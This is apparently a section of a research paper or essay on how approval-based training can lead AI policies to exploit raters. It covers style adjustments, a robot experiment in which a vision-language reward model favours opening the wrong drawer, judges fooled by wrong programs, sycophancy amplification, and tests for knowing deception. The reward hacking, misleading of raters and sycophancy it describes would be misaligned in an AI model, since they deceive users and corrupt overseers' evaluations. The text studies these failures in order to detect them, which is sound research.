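Those who regard style as a nuisance can argue that approval shouldn't be blamed for the whole gap, because the correctness arm was never rewarded for explaining itself well. Style is also easy to change without training. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the same GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed, and its win rate with a model judge was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. If one line in a prompt can do this, a difference in style between two arms may be weak evidence of what they learned from their rewards.

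The opposing view is that style is what misleads raters. An approval reward may favour an assured tone because raters check assured answers less carefully. Removing the tone would then remove the effect, much as a trial of a blood-pressure drug would miss its benefit if it compared only patients with equal blood pressure. In the both-wrong set of Wen and colleagues' reading task, the starting policy and the approval arm always chose the same answer, so raters must have become more accepting because of the arguments. Raters also gave full confidence to more wrong arguments after approval training.

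Some of that is content, though. Wen and colleagues describe selectively quoted passages and causal claims with subtle fallacies, which are part of what an argument claims. Removing contradictions from an argument falls somewhere between style and content. Researchers need to specify in advance which features they count as style, because a broad definition could remove nearly any method of persuasion from the comparison.

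The two sides are answering different questions. The unadjusted difference, f_A − f_C, estimates how many more errors raters would accept if developers trained on approval instead of correctness. The style-adjusted difference estimates whether raters would still accept more errors if both policies wrote in the same style. Researchers choose the reward, and the reward then shapes the style, so style is a mediator (a step between the cause and its effect) and doesn't bias the unadjusted difference. The unadjusted difference should therefore remain the main result, reported with an adjusted one to help explain where it comes from.

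Researchers should apply any adjustment to right answers too, because a style that raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers may only have made raters more lenient.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

The easiest adjustment uses ratings the researchers already have. They add a term for style, such as γ · length, to the mixed model of raters' verdicts, so that the approval-arm coefficient β compares wrong answers of equal length. Suppose raters accept 40% of short wrong answers and 60% of long ones, whichever arm wrote them. If 80% of the approval arm's wrong answers are long, compared with 20% of the correctness arm's, the false-positive rates are 56% and 44%. The adjustment would attribute the whole 12-point difference to length.

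Two public leaderboards use this kind of regression to rank chatbots. For Chatbot Arena, whose visitors compare pairs of replies, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the number of tokens, headings, bold phrases and lists to the regression that produces its scores. They measured each difference as a proportion of the two replies' total:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

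Replies of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this scale, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the adjustment.

AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare replies with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to predict the win rate if both replies were equally long. After this adjustment, the GPT-4 model's win rates under the concise and detailed prompts were 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer than before. The adjustment also raised the ranking's correlation with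 Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

Those results show that the adjustment makes a leaderboard harder to manipulate, but in a rater study, length must also not be a proxy for something else that affects acceptance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that written-out reasoning may make a reply both longer and better, in which case the regression would count some of the improvement in quality as an effect of length.

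Dubois and colleagues identified a related weakness. A developer could deliberately cut short the replies on which a model did badly, and the regression would then attribute their poor performance to length. They reduced this risk with a small penalty on the length coefficient. A correctness arm could unintentionally produce the same pattern by writing a brief, vague explanation whenever it guesses. Raters might reject those explanations for their vagueness, while the regression would attribute the rejections to length.

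The arms must also overlap in style. If every wrong answer from the approval arm has more than 150 tokens and every one from the correctness arm has fewer than 60, no ratings exist for answers of equal length. The regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for overlap, and suggests prompting the models for shorter or longer answers where there is none. Plotting both arms' lengths is enough to reveal the problem.

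### Rewriting all answers in one voice

Tone and organization are hard to quantify, so researchers may prefer to have a language model rewrite every output from both arms in the same plain voice and show raters only the rewritten versions. This controls for aspects of style that a regression would miss, but it works only if the rewriter preserves the mistakes.

In the drawing problem from Wang's experiments, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 pictures up to 31 instead of 41. A rewriter could damage this example in several ways:

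- It might correct the total to 41, so that the answer is no longer wrong.
- It might report the total of 31 without the three numbers, so that a rater can't check the sum.
- It might change 28 to 18, so that the sum works and the mistake moves to an earlier step.

Only the correction changes the final answer, so a check that compares answers before and after rewriting would miss the other two.

Silent corrections can distort the result considerably. Suppose raters would accept 45 of 100 wrong answers in their original wording. The rewriter corrects 10 of them, and raters now accept 9 of those 10 instead of 2. If the researchers keep the old labels, the false-positive rate rises to 52%. If they remove the corrected answers, the rate still rises to 48% (43 of 90), because the rewriter has mostly fixed mistakes that raters would have caught. It is safest to drop a question from both arms whenever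 the rewriter changes either answer's correctness, and to report how often this happened in each arm.

Kim and Lee show that a model can reliably keep the final answer when it rewrites a solution. They trained a Llama-2-7B model to solve maths problems, then trained a separate "translator" to put its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained to be both correct and checkable reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people.

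But their translator would be a poor choice for a rater study, because its training encourages persuasion. When the solver is wrong, a translation that keeps its answer has to argue for a wrong answer, and Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that this means tricking the verifier. Their practical reward penalizes very convincing translations of wrong answers, but it penalizes unconvincing ones even more. A rewriter for a rater study should not be rewarded for persuasion, given the gold answer, or told which arm wrote the text.

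Programs are easier to rewrite safely than arguments. Researchers can ask for consistent names, layout and helper functions, then keep a rewritten program only if it passes and fails exactly the same tests as the original. This would help show how much of the APPS result came from tangled code. No similar check exists for arguments, so someone with the gold answer and plenty of time should read a sample of the rewritten ones and check that each flaw is still present and equally visible.

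### Exchanging styles between the arms

Rewriting both arms' answers in one voice gives a single adjusted difference, which may depend on the voice. To test whether it does, researchers rewrite the approval arm's wrong answers in the correctness arm's style, and vice versa. Different raters judge the four answers to each question. The false-positive rates below are invented to show a possible result.

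| | Approval style | Control style |
|---|---|---|
| Approval arm's content | 65% | 45% |
| Correctness arm's content | 58% | 42% |

The original arms differ by 65 − 42 = 23 points. We can divide this difference between style and content by changing one at a time. Changing the approval arm's style first lowers the rate from 65% to 45%, and then changing its content lowers it to 42%. In this order, style accounts for 20 points and content for 3.

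If we change the content first, the rate falls from 65% to 58%, and changing the style then lowers it to 42%. Now content accounts for 7 points and style for 16. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the approval style adds 20 points to the approval arm's content but only 16 to the correctness arm's. The extra 4 points appear only when that content and that style occur together, and each route assigns them to whichever is changed first:

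23 = 16 (style alone) + 3 (content alone) + 4 (both together).

Such an interaction would make sense if, for example, an invented quotation is more convincing in confident than in hesitant prose. Researchers could divide the 4 points equally and report 18 points for style and 5 for content, but the equal split is a convention that can't be tested with the data. Publishing all four rates is clearer and also shows why the choice of a single style matters. The arms would differ by 3 points if every answer were in the control style and by 7 if every answer were in the approval style.

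The choice of route can depend on the practical question. For a developer who plans to keep the approval-trained policy and rewrite its answers plainly, the relevant result is the fall from 65% to 45%. The rise from 42% to 58% is more relevant to asking what would happen if the correctness-trained policy learned to write like the approval-trained one.

Researchers have to rule out an effect of rewriting itself before they interpret the interaction. In the table, the 65% and 42% come from original answers, and the 45% and 58% come from rewritten answers. If awkward rewriting lowered acceptance by 2 points, the rewritten answers would have had rates of 47% and 60% without it. Style would then account for 18 points and content for 5, whichever pair of rates is used to measure each, and the interaction would disappear.

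*RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how one attribute of a text affects a reward model's score, uses rewrites of rewrites as well as single rewrites. Researchers can do the same here by rewriting the approval arm's answers in the control style and then back into the approval style, and doing the reverse for the correctness arm. All four cells then contain rewritten text. Answers returned to their original style have been rewritten twice rather than once, so researchers should still compare them with the originals to see how much rewriting changes acceptance.

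Sample size limits how precisely a study can attribute the difference to style or content. With 100 independent wrong answers in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for the average effect of style or content, and about 19 points for the interaction. The 18-point effect of style would be clear, but the true effect of content, estimated at 5 points, could easily be zero. Reducing the interaction's margin to 4 points would require about 2,300 wrong answers per cell. A rater study of ordinary size can therefore show whether style explains most of a large difference, but not that content explains none of it.

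## From a difference in errors to a claim of exploitation

Suppose a well-designed study finds that raters accept more wrong answers from the approval arm than from the correctness arm. This comparison of false-positive rates bears directly only on whether the approval reward caused the difference. The claims that the approval arm exploits its raters and that it knowingly deceives them each need their own evidence.

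### A controlled comparison with robots

The most fully controlled comparison of the two rewards comes from robotics. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The approval reward came from Robometer, a vision-language model used instead of a human rater, which estimates the probability that the robot succeeded from eight camera frames and a written instruction. The correctness reward came from the simulator, which measured how far the middle drawer was open at the end as a fraction of the required 54 mm.

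Both arms of the experiment began from the same policy, trained on demonstrations. That policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer, already partly open, more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues call these wrong-object failures. Robometer gave them an average score of 0.61, almost as high as the 0.64 it gave successes. The average score over all attempts was 0.32, because most failures achieved very little.

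| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B, another vision-language model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Two ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. The success rate rose after Robometer training, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Wrong-object failures made up 17% of all failures at the start, 34% after Robometer training and 23% after training on task completion. The rise to 23% came mostly from a drop in other failures.

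With five training runs per reward, policies trained on Robometer had 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than those trained on task completion (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0; exact permutation test, p = .008). With three more runs of each, the difference was 8.3 points and the p-value was .0002. Wrong-object failures increased more in every Robometer run than in any completion run, so both p-values are as small as they can be with that many runs. The two sets of policies ended at nearly the same KL distance from the starting policy (2.46 and 2.33 per decision), so the Robometer policies had not simply moved further from it.

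Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot without further training, with 120 trials per condition in interleaved rounds. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the completion policies in 10.0%. The error rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for the completion policies, with an interval from about 4 to 25.

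In a task where the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy cube, the starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues also predicted that Robometer training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements, the one with a similar-looking decoy in the favoured position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

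The repaired reward in the table's last row shows which flaw was responsible. After each attempt, the researchers moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place in the simulator, re-rendered the frames and had Robometer score them. Pulling the upper drawer then earned nothing. Wrong-object failures rose no more than under task completion, and on the stacking task they disappeared. When the researchers re-rendered the frames without moving anything back, the errors still increased, so re-rendering alone didn't fix the problem. On the physical robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Those trials ran after the others, so changes in conditions could have affected them.

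These results make it very likely that Robometer's reward caused the rise. They cover two tasks and one kind of mistake, and the correctness arm received partial credit instead of a strict 1 or 0.

### Reweighting errors the policy already makes

The KL-penalized objective explains how a reward can do this. For an answer y with reward r(y), starting probability π₀(y) and trained probability π(y), consider

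r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

If this quantity is higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to the higher one improves the objective. At the optimum, no such move helps, so the quantity must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results.

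Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting policy's answers are 50% correct, 10% convincing errors and 40% plain errors. If the approval rewards for these are 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the multipliers are e² = 7.39, e^1.8 = 6.05 and e^0.4 = 1.49. The correctness rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so both kinds of error have a multiplier of 1.

| Answers | Starting share | After approval training | After correctness training |
|---|---|---|---|
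| Correct | 50% | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| Convincing errors | 10% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| Plain errors | 40% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Convincing errors as a share of all errors | 20% | 50% | 20% |

If raters accept 80% of convincing errors and 10% of plain ones, the false-positive rate is 24% for both the starting policy and the correctness arm, and 45% for the approval arm. The 21-point difference is entirely due to the reward. It arises because convincing errors make up a larger share of the approval arm's errors, not because that arm makes new kinds of errors or more persuasive versions of existing ones.

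Correct answers have no effect on the balance between the two kinds of error. Approval training multiplies the odds of a convincing error over a plain one by

exp[(0.9 − 0.2)/0.5] = 4.06,

whatever reward correct answers receive. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.25, convincing errors make up 80% of all errors, although their share of all answers falls slightly, from 12.4% to 11.5%. A rising false-positive rate can therefore accompany a falling number of convincing errors.

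The formula also gives a simple test to run before training. When the penalty is strong, a type of output becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average for the outputs it competes with. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average reward of 0.61, against an overall average of 0.32, so the test predicts more of them. On the re-rendered frames, they averaged 0.19 against 0.27, so the test does not predict an increase. Luo and colleagues report that the test's predictions were correct in all nine of their main studies, and they had made seven of those predictions before training.

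#### How much does reweighting explain?

To test how well the formula predicts the size of the change, Luo and colleagues reweighted 512 attempts made by the starting policy, choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. This predicted a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, and the eight Robometer runs averaged a rise of 10.2. New or altered movements may account for the other 3 points, but the measured figure has a margin of about 3.4 points, which is larger than the gap. For the completion runs, the formula predicted a fall of 2.5 points, but these failures rose by 1.9. The formula is only an approximation here because the training controlled the size of each update instead of penalizing the total distance from the starting policy.

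In a simpler version of the experiment, training could only reweight the robot's existing behaviors. Luo and colleagues froze the robot's network and trained only 24 numbers, which set how often the robot used each of 24 fixed sequences of random noise. Each sequence led the network to produce different movements. In one run, Robometer training raised wrong-object failures from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and cut successes from 12 to 4. Training the same 24 numbers on task completion gave 54 successes and 1 wrong-object failure.

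Selection can have a similar effect without training. Zhou had a small language model write 16 programs for each problem, then act as the judge and pick one. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge picked from 16, the gap was 0.59, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. The selection favoured programs that looked right to the judge.

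### Does this count as exploitation?

One objection is that reweighting is too ordinary to be called exploitation. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer, and training only made it do so more often, whereas "exploitation" suggests that the policy found a weakness and learned to use it.

But approval training exploits raters, in the sense used here, if it causes them to accept wrong outputs more often, and reweighting meets that definition. Reweighting also matters in practice, since a user whose robot opens the wrong drawer in 24% of attempts instead of 8% is worse off, even though the robot occasionally made that mistake before. And selection among existing variants can produce highly specialized results, as it does in animal breeding, without anything in the process understanding the goal.

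Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's narrower definition requires true performance to fall while the reward rises. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this pattern as a sign of over-optimization but says it doesn't cover every case. In one example, a revised prompt adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary, and the judge's pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. The drawer experiment is a clear case of a reward teaching a policy the wrong thing, but it wouldn't meet the narrower definition either, because success rose along with the wrong-object failures.

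The more serious difficulty is that a positive f_A − f_C doesn't by itself show that the rater had a weakness that training used, since correctness training may simply have lowered the false-positive rate. A claim of exploitation is much stronger with three further results:

- The approval arm's false-positive rate is higher than that of a policy trained on random rewards.
- The errors that became more common already earned too much reward when the starting policy made them.
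- Correcting that excess reward, and changing nothing else, removes most of the rise.

Luo and colleagues have good evidence for the last two. They had no random-reward arm, but the starting policy and the repaired reward make it unlikely that training in general explains the rise.

Researchers can correct a reward precisely by changing individual verdicts. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Eric A. (2026) trained language models to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. One judge wrongly rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Changing only those 12 verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. This traces the behaviour to those verdicts, whereas replacing the whole reward shows only that something in it was responsible.

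A study with human raters could use the same approach. If the approval arm has learned to invent quotations, researchers could find the training verdicts that accepted invented quotations, reverse them, and train again. A large fall in the false-positive rate would identify the raters' acceptance of invented quotations as the weakness. The researchers would also need to reverse an equal number of unrelated verdicts in another arm, because any change to the verdicts might affect training.

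Yue and Eric A. also found that exploitation doesn't always generalize. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that one question. Researchers who test only new questions could miss such errors. This risk matters less for the kinds of errors in the drawer and maths experiments, which appeared on new attempts and new problems.

### Why the contrast doesn't show knowledge or intent

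The reweighting formula contains a starting probability, a reward and a penalty, but no term for what the policy knows. In the experiment with the frozen robot network, the trained part was only a list of 24 numbers. Even the fully trained robot policies acted on their current observations and did not receive the written instruction that Robometer used, so they had no way to know that someone had asked for a different drawer. As Wahi points out, an optimizer can favour outputs that benefit from an evaluator's weakness without representing that weakness.

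A language model might know enough to deceive raters knowingly, since it can often tell a right answer from a wrong one and has read a great deal about how people are persuaded. That makes knowing deception possible, but if 24 numbers can produce a large rise in rewarded errors, the same rise in a language model isn't evidence that it knowingly deceived raters. The title of Wen and colleagues' study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, is justified if "mislead" describes the effect on raters, but the false-positive rate doesn't show that the effect was intended.

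#### Evidence of knowledge

To show that a policy knew its answer was wrong, researchers need to find that information in the policy at the time it answered, not just show that it can solve the problem under other conditions. Zhou's policy got only about 20% of problems right when the format suppressed its reasoning, but the same model solved 93% as a judge that had to work out its own answer. The model could therefore solve most of the problems the policy got wrong. But the policy may not have had the correct answers when it wrote the wrong ones, because the format kept it from working them out.

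Asking the policy whether its answer is correct has a different problem, because training specifically selected answers that the original model, acting as the judge, would accept. The original model accepted 91% of the trained policy's wrong answers, but given that selection, this is not independent evidence that the errors were sincere.

A better approach would be to train a simple classifier on the starting policy's internal activations to predict whether its answers are correct. A classifier can pick up on difficulty or an unusual topic instead, so it should be able to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. If it then identified convincing errors in the approval arm as reliably as plain ones, the activations would contain information about the error. Researchers would still have to show that the policy uses this information. One test is to alter the relevant activations and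 see whether the policy corrects itself or changes how it argues.

#### Evidence of intent

Intent would require the policy not only to know that its answer is wrong, but to give that answer because it expects the rater to believe it. A practical test of this is to keep the question the same and change what the policy is told about the rater.

Suppose convincing errors make up 50% of the approval arm's errors when the prompt describes a rater with three minutes, and 20% when it describes a rater who has the gold answer. That would suggest the errors depend on the rater's ability to catch them. If the share stayed at 50%, a fixed habit would be the simpler explanation.

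The policy might still have learned a link between certain prompts and certain styles. Researchers can test this by describing, in the prompt, kinds of raters that never appeared in training. If the policy is exploiting raters, it should make more arithmetic errors for a rater who can't check arithmetic and more quotation errors for one who can't check quotations. If the correctness arm's errors change just as much on the same prompts, the sensitivity probably came from the model's original training and not from the approval reward.

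Unlike a difference in average false-positive rates, this pattern would be evidence that the policy adapts its errors to what a particular person can detect. It would still be debatable whether "intent" is the right word for a language model.

### Does exploiting a proxy carry over to people?

An approval arm usually trains against a reward model or a model judge, so it may learn to exploit weaknesses that people don't have. The wrong-drawer failures are probably an example. Luo and colleagues suggest that a person could label the attempts by watching the videos, since it is easy to see which drawer opened. If people were the raters, the large difference between the arms might almost disappear.

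Zhou's errors were more general, fooling larger judges as well as judges from other model families. Acceptance rose from 59% to 83% for a Qwen judge with 8 billion parameters and from 57% to 77% for one with 14 billion. For a panel that accepted an answer only if judges from all three families accepted it, acceptance rose from 44% to 55% in the most conservative run.

Using the panel as the training reward didn't help. The panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for a larger judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. The three judges tended to make the same mistakes, so if one accepted a wrong answer, the others were likely to accept it.

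A further experiment links this transfer to whether the policy fooled its training judge. Zhou trained a Gemma policy on its own verdicts in five runs, and its acceptance rate rose in three of them. A separate Qwen judge accepted 35% of the policy's wrong answers before training. It accepted 62% and 64% after two of the runs in which the policy fooled the training judge, and 31% after a run in which it didn't. The Qwen judge's errors therefore rose with exploitation rather than with training in general.

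Transfer between language models is weaker evidence about people, because the models may share habits that people lack. Zhou identified one such habit. A judge told to solve the problem itself still accepted 72% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The proposed answer had evidently influenced the judge's own working. Writing down an answer first depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and on programming problems it made the smallest judge's results worse.

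People can also be influenced by an answer they have already read, especially when they don't have time to work out their own. If this influence explains the raters' errors, asking them to commit to an answer before they read the policy's answer should narrow the difference between the arms, but only on questions they can answer. This prediction comes from experiments with models, and a rater study could test it directly.

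Judges also differ in how easily a policy can fool them. Wang trained the smaller policy against three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A Qwen judge later accepted 37% of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected, compared with 67% for a Llama judge and 85% for an OLMo judge. Within a model family, larger judges did better. A result from one judge is therefore a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect in people.

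#### When the weakness comes from people

Transfer is more likely when a reward model has learned its weakness from human preferences. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, is a good example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the reweighting formula to work out when feedback training increases it. If p is the share of answers that agree with the false belief, then under a strong KL penalty

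change in p ≈ p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β.

With β = 1 and a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of agreement, a policy that agrees 30% of the time will agree about 4 points more often after training. One that agrees 2% of the time will agree only about 0.4 points more often, because a policy that almost always corrects the user has little agreement for the reward to amplify.

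The gap originates in the raters' comparisons. For the standard reward model, Shapira and colleagues prove that it favours agreement when the average log-odds of raters preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. This requires the reward model to fit the raters' preferences exactly. It is different from asking what most raters prefer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten comparisons, and 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average is

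0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09,

so the reward slightly favours correction, even though agreement wins most comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with public reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30–40% of the questions. They then had another model write several answers to each question and picked the one with the highest reward. Picking from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the rest. This supports the predicted direction, but the experiment tested selection rather than training and had no correctness-trained control.

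Raters can also prefer an agreeable answer without being fooled by it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose such an answer because it seems supportive, even if they know it is false, or because they share the user's misconception. Only in the second case would they accept the answer as correct. A study of which answers raters prefer could therefore find a large effect of approval training where a study of false-positive rates finds none.

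They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question rates the answers. New raters who did not write the questions would help test this.

#### New raters and experts

A study of exploitation should next show the same wrong answers from both arms to several kinds of evaluator. New raters should have the same time limit as the original ones. If the difference between the arms persists, it doesn't depend on the particular people or model that supplied the reward. Wen and colleagues' raters played no part in training the policies, so their study already provides some evidence of this kind.

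Repeating the comparison with experts who have more time shows how much the result depends on the raters' limits. If the approval arm's false-positive rate exceeds the correctness arm's by 18 percentage points with ordinary raters but only 3 with experts, the approval arm is mainly exploiting limited time or knowledge. This is still exploitation, because the people who use the policy may have the same limits, but more careful checking could prevent most of the harm.

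If the difference remained at 18 points with experts, researchers should first check the gold answers that the experts disputed. If those answers are right, the approval reward has favoured errors that even careful specialists miss. Giving raters more time would then do little to improve the reward. They would need new information, such as the result of a test they can run or a source they can consult.
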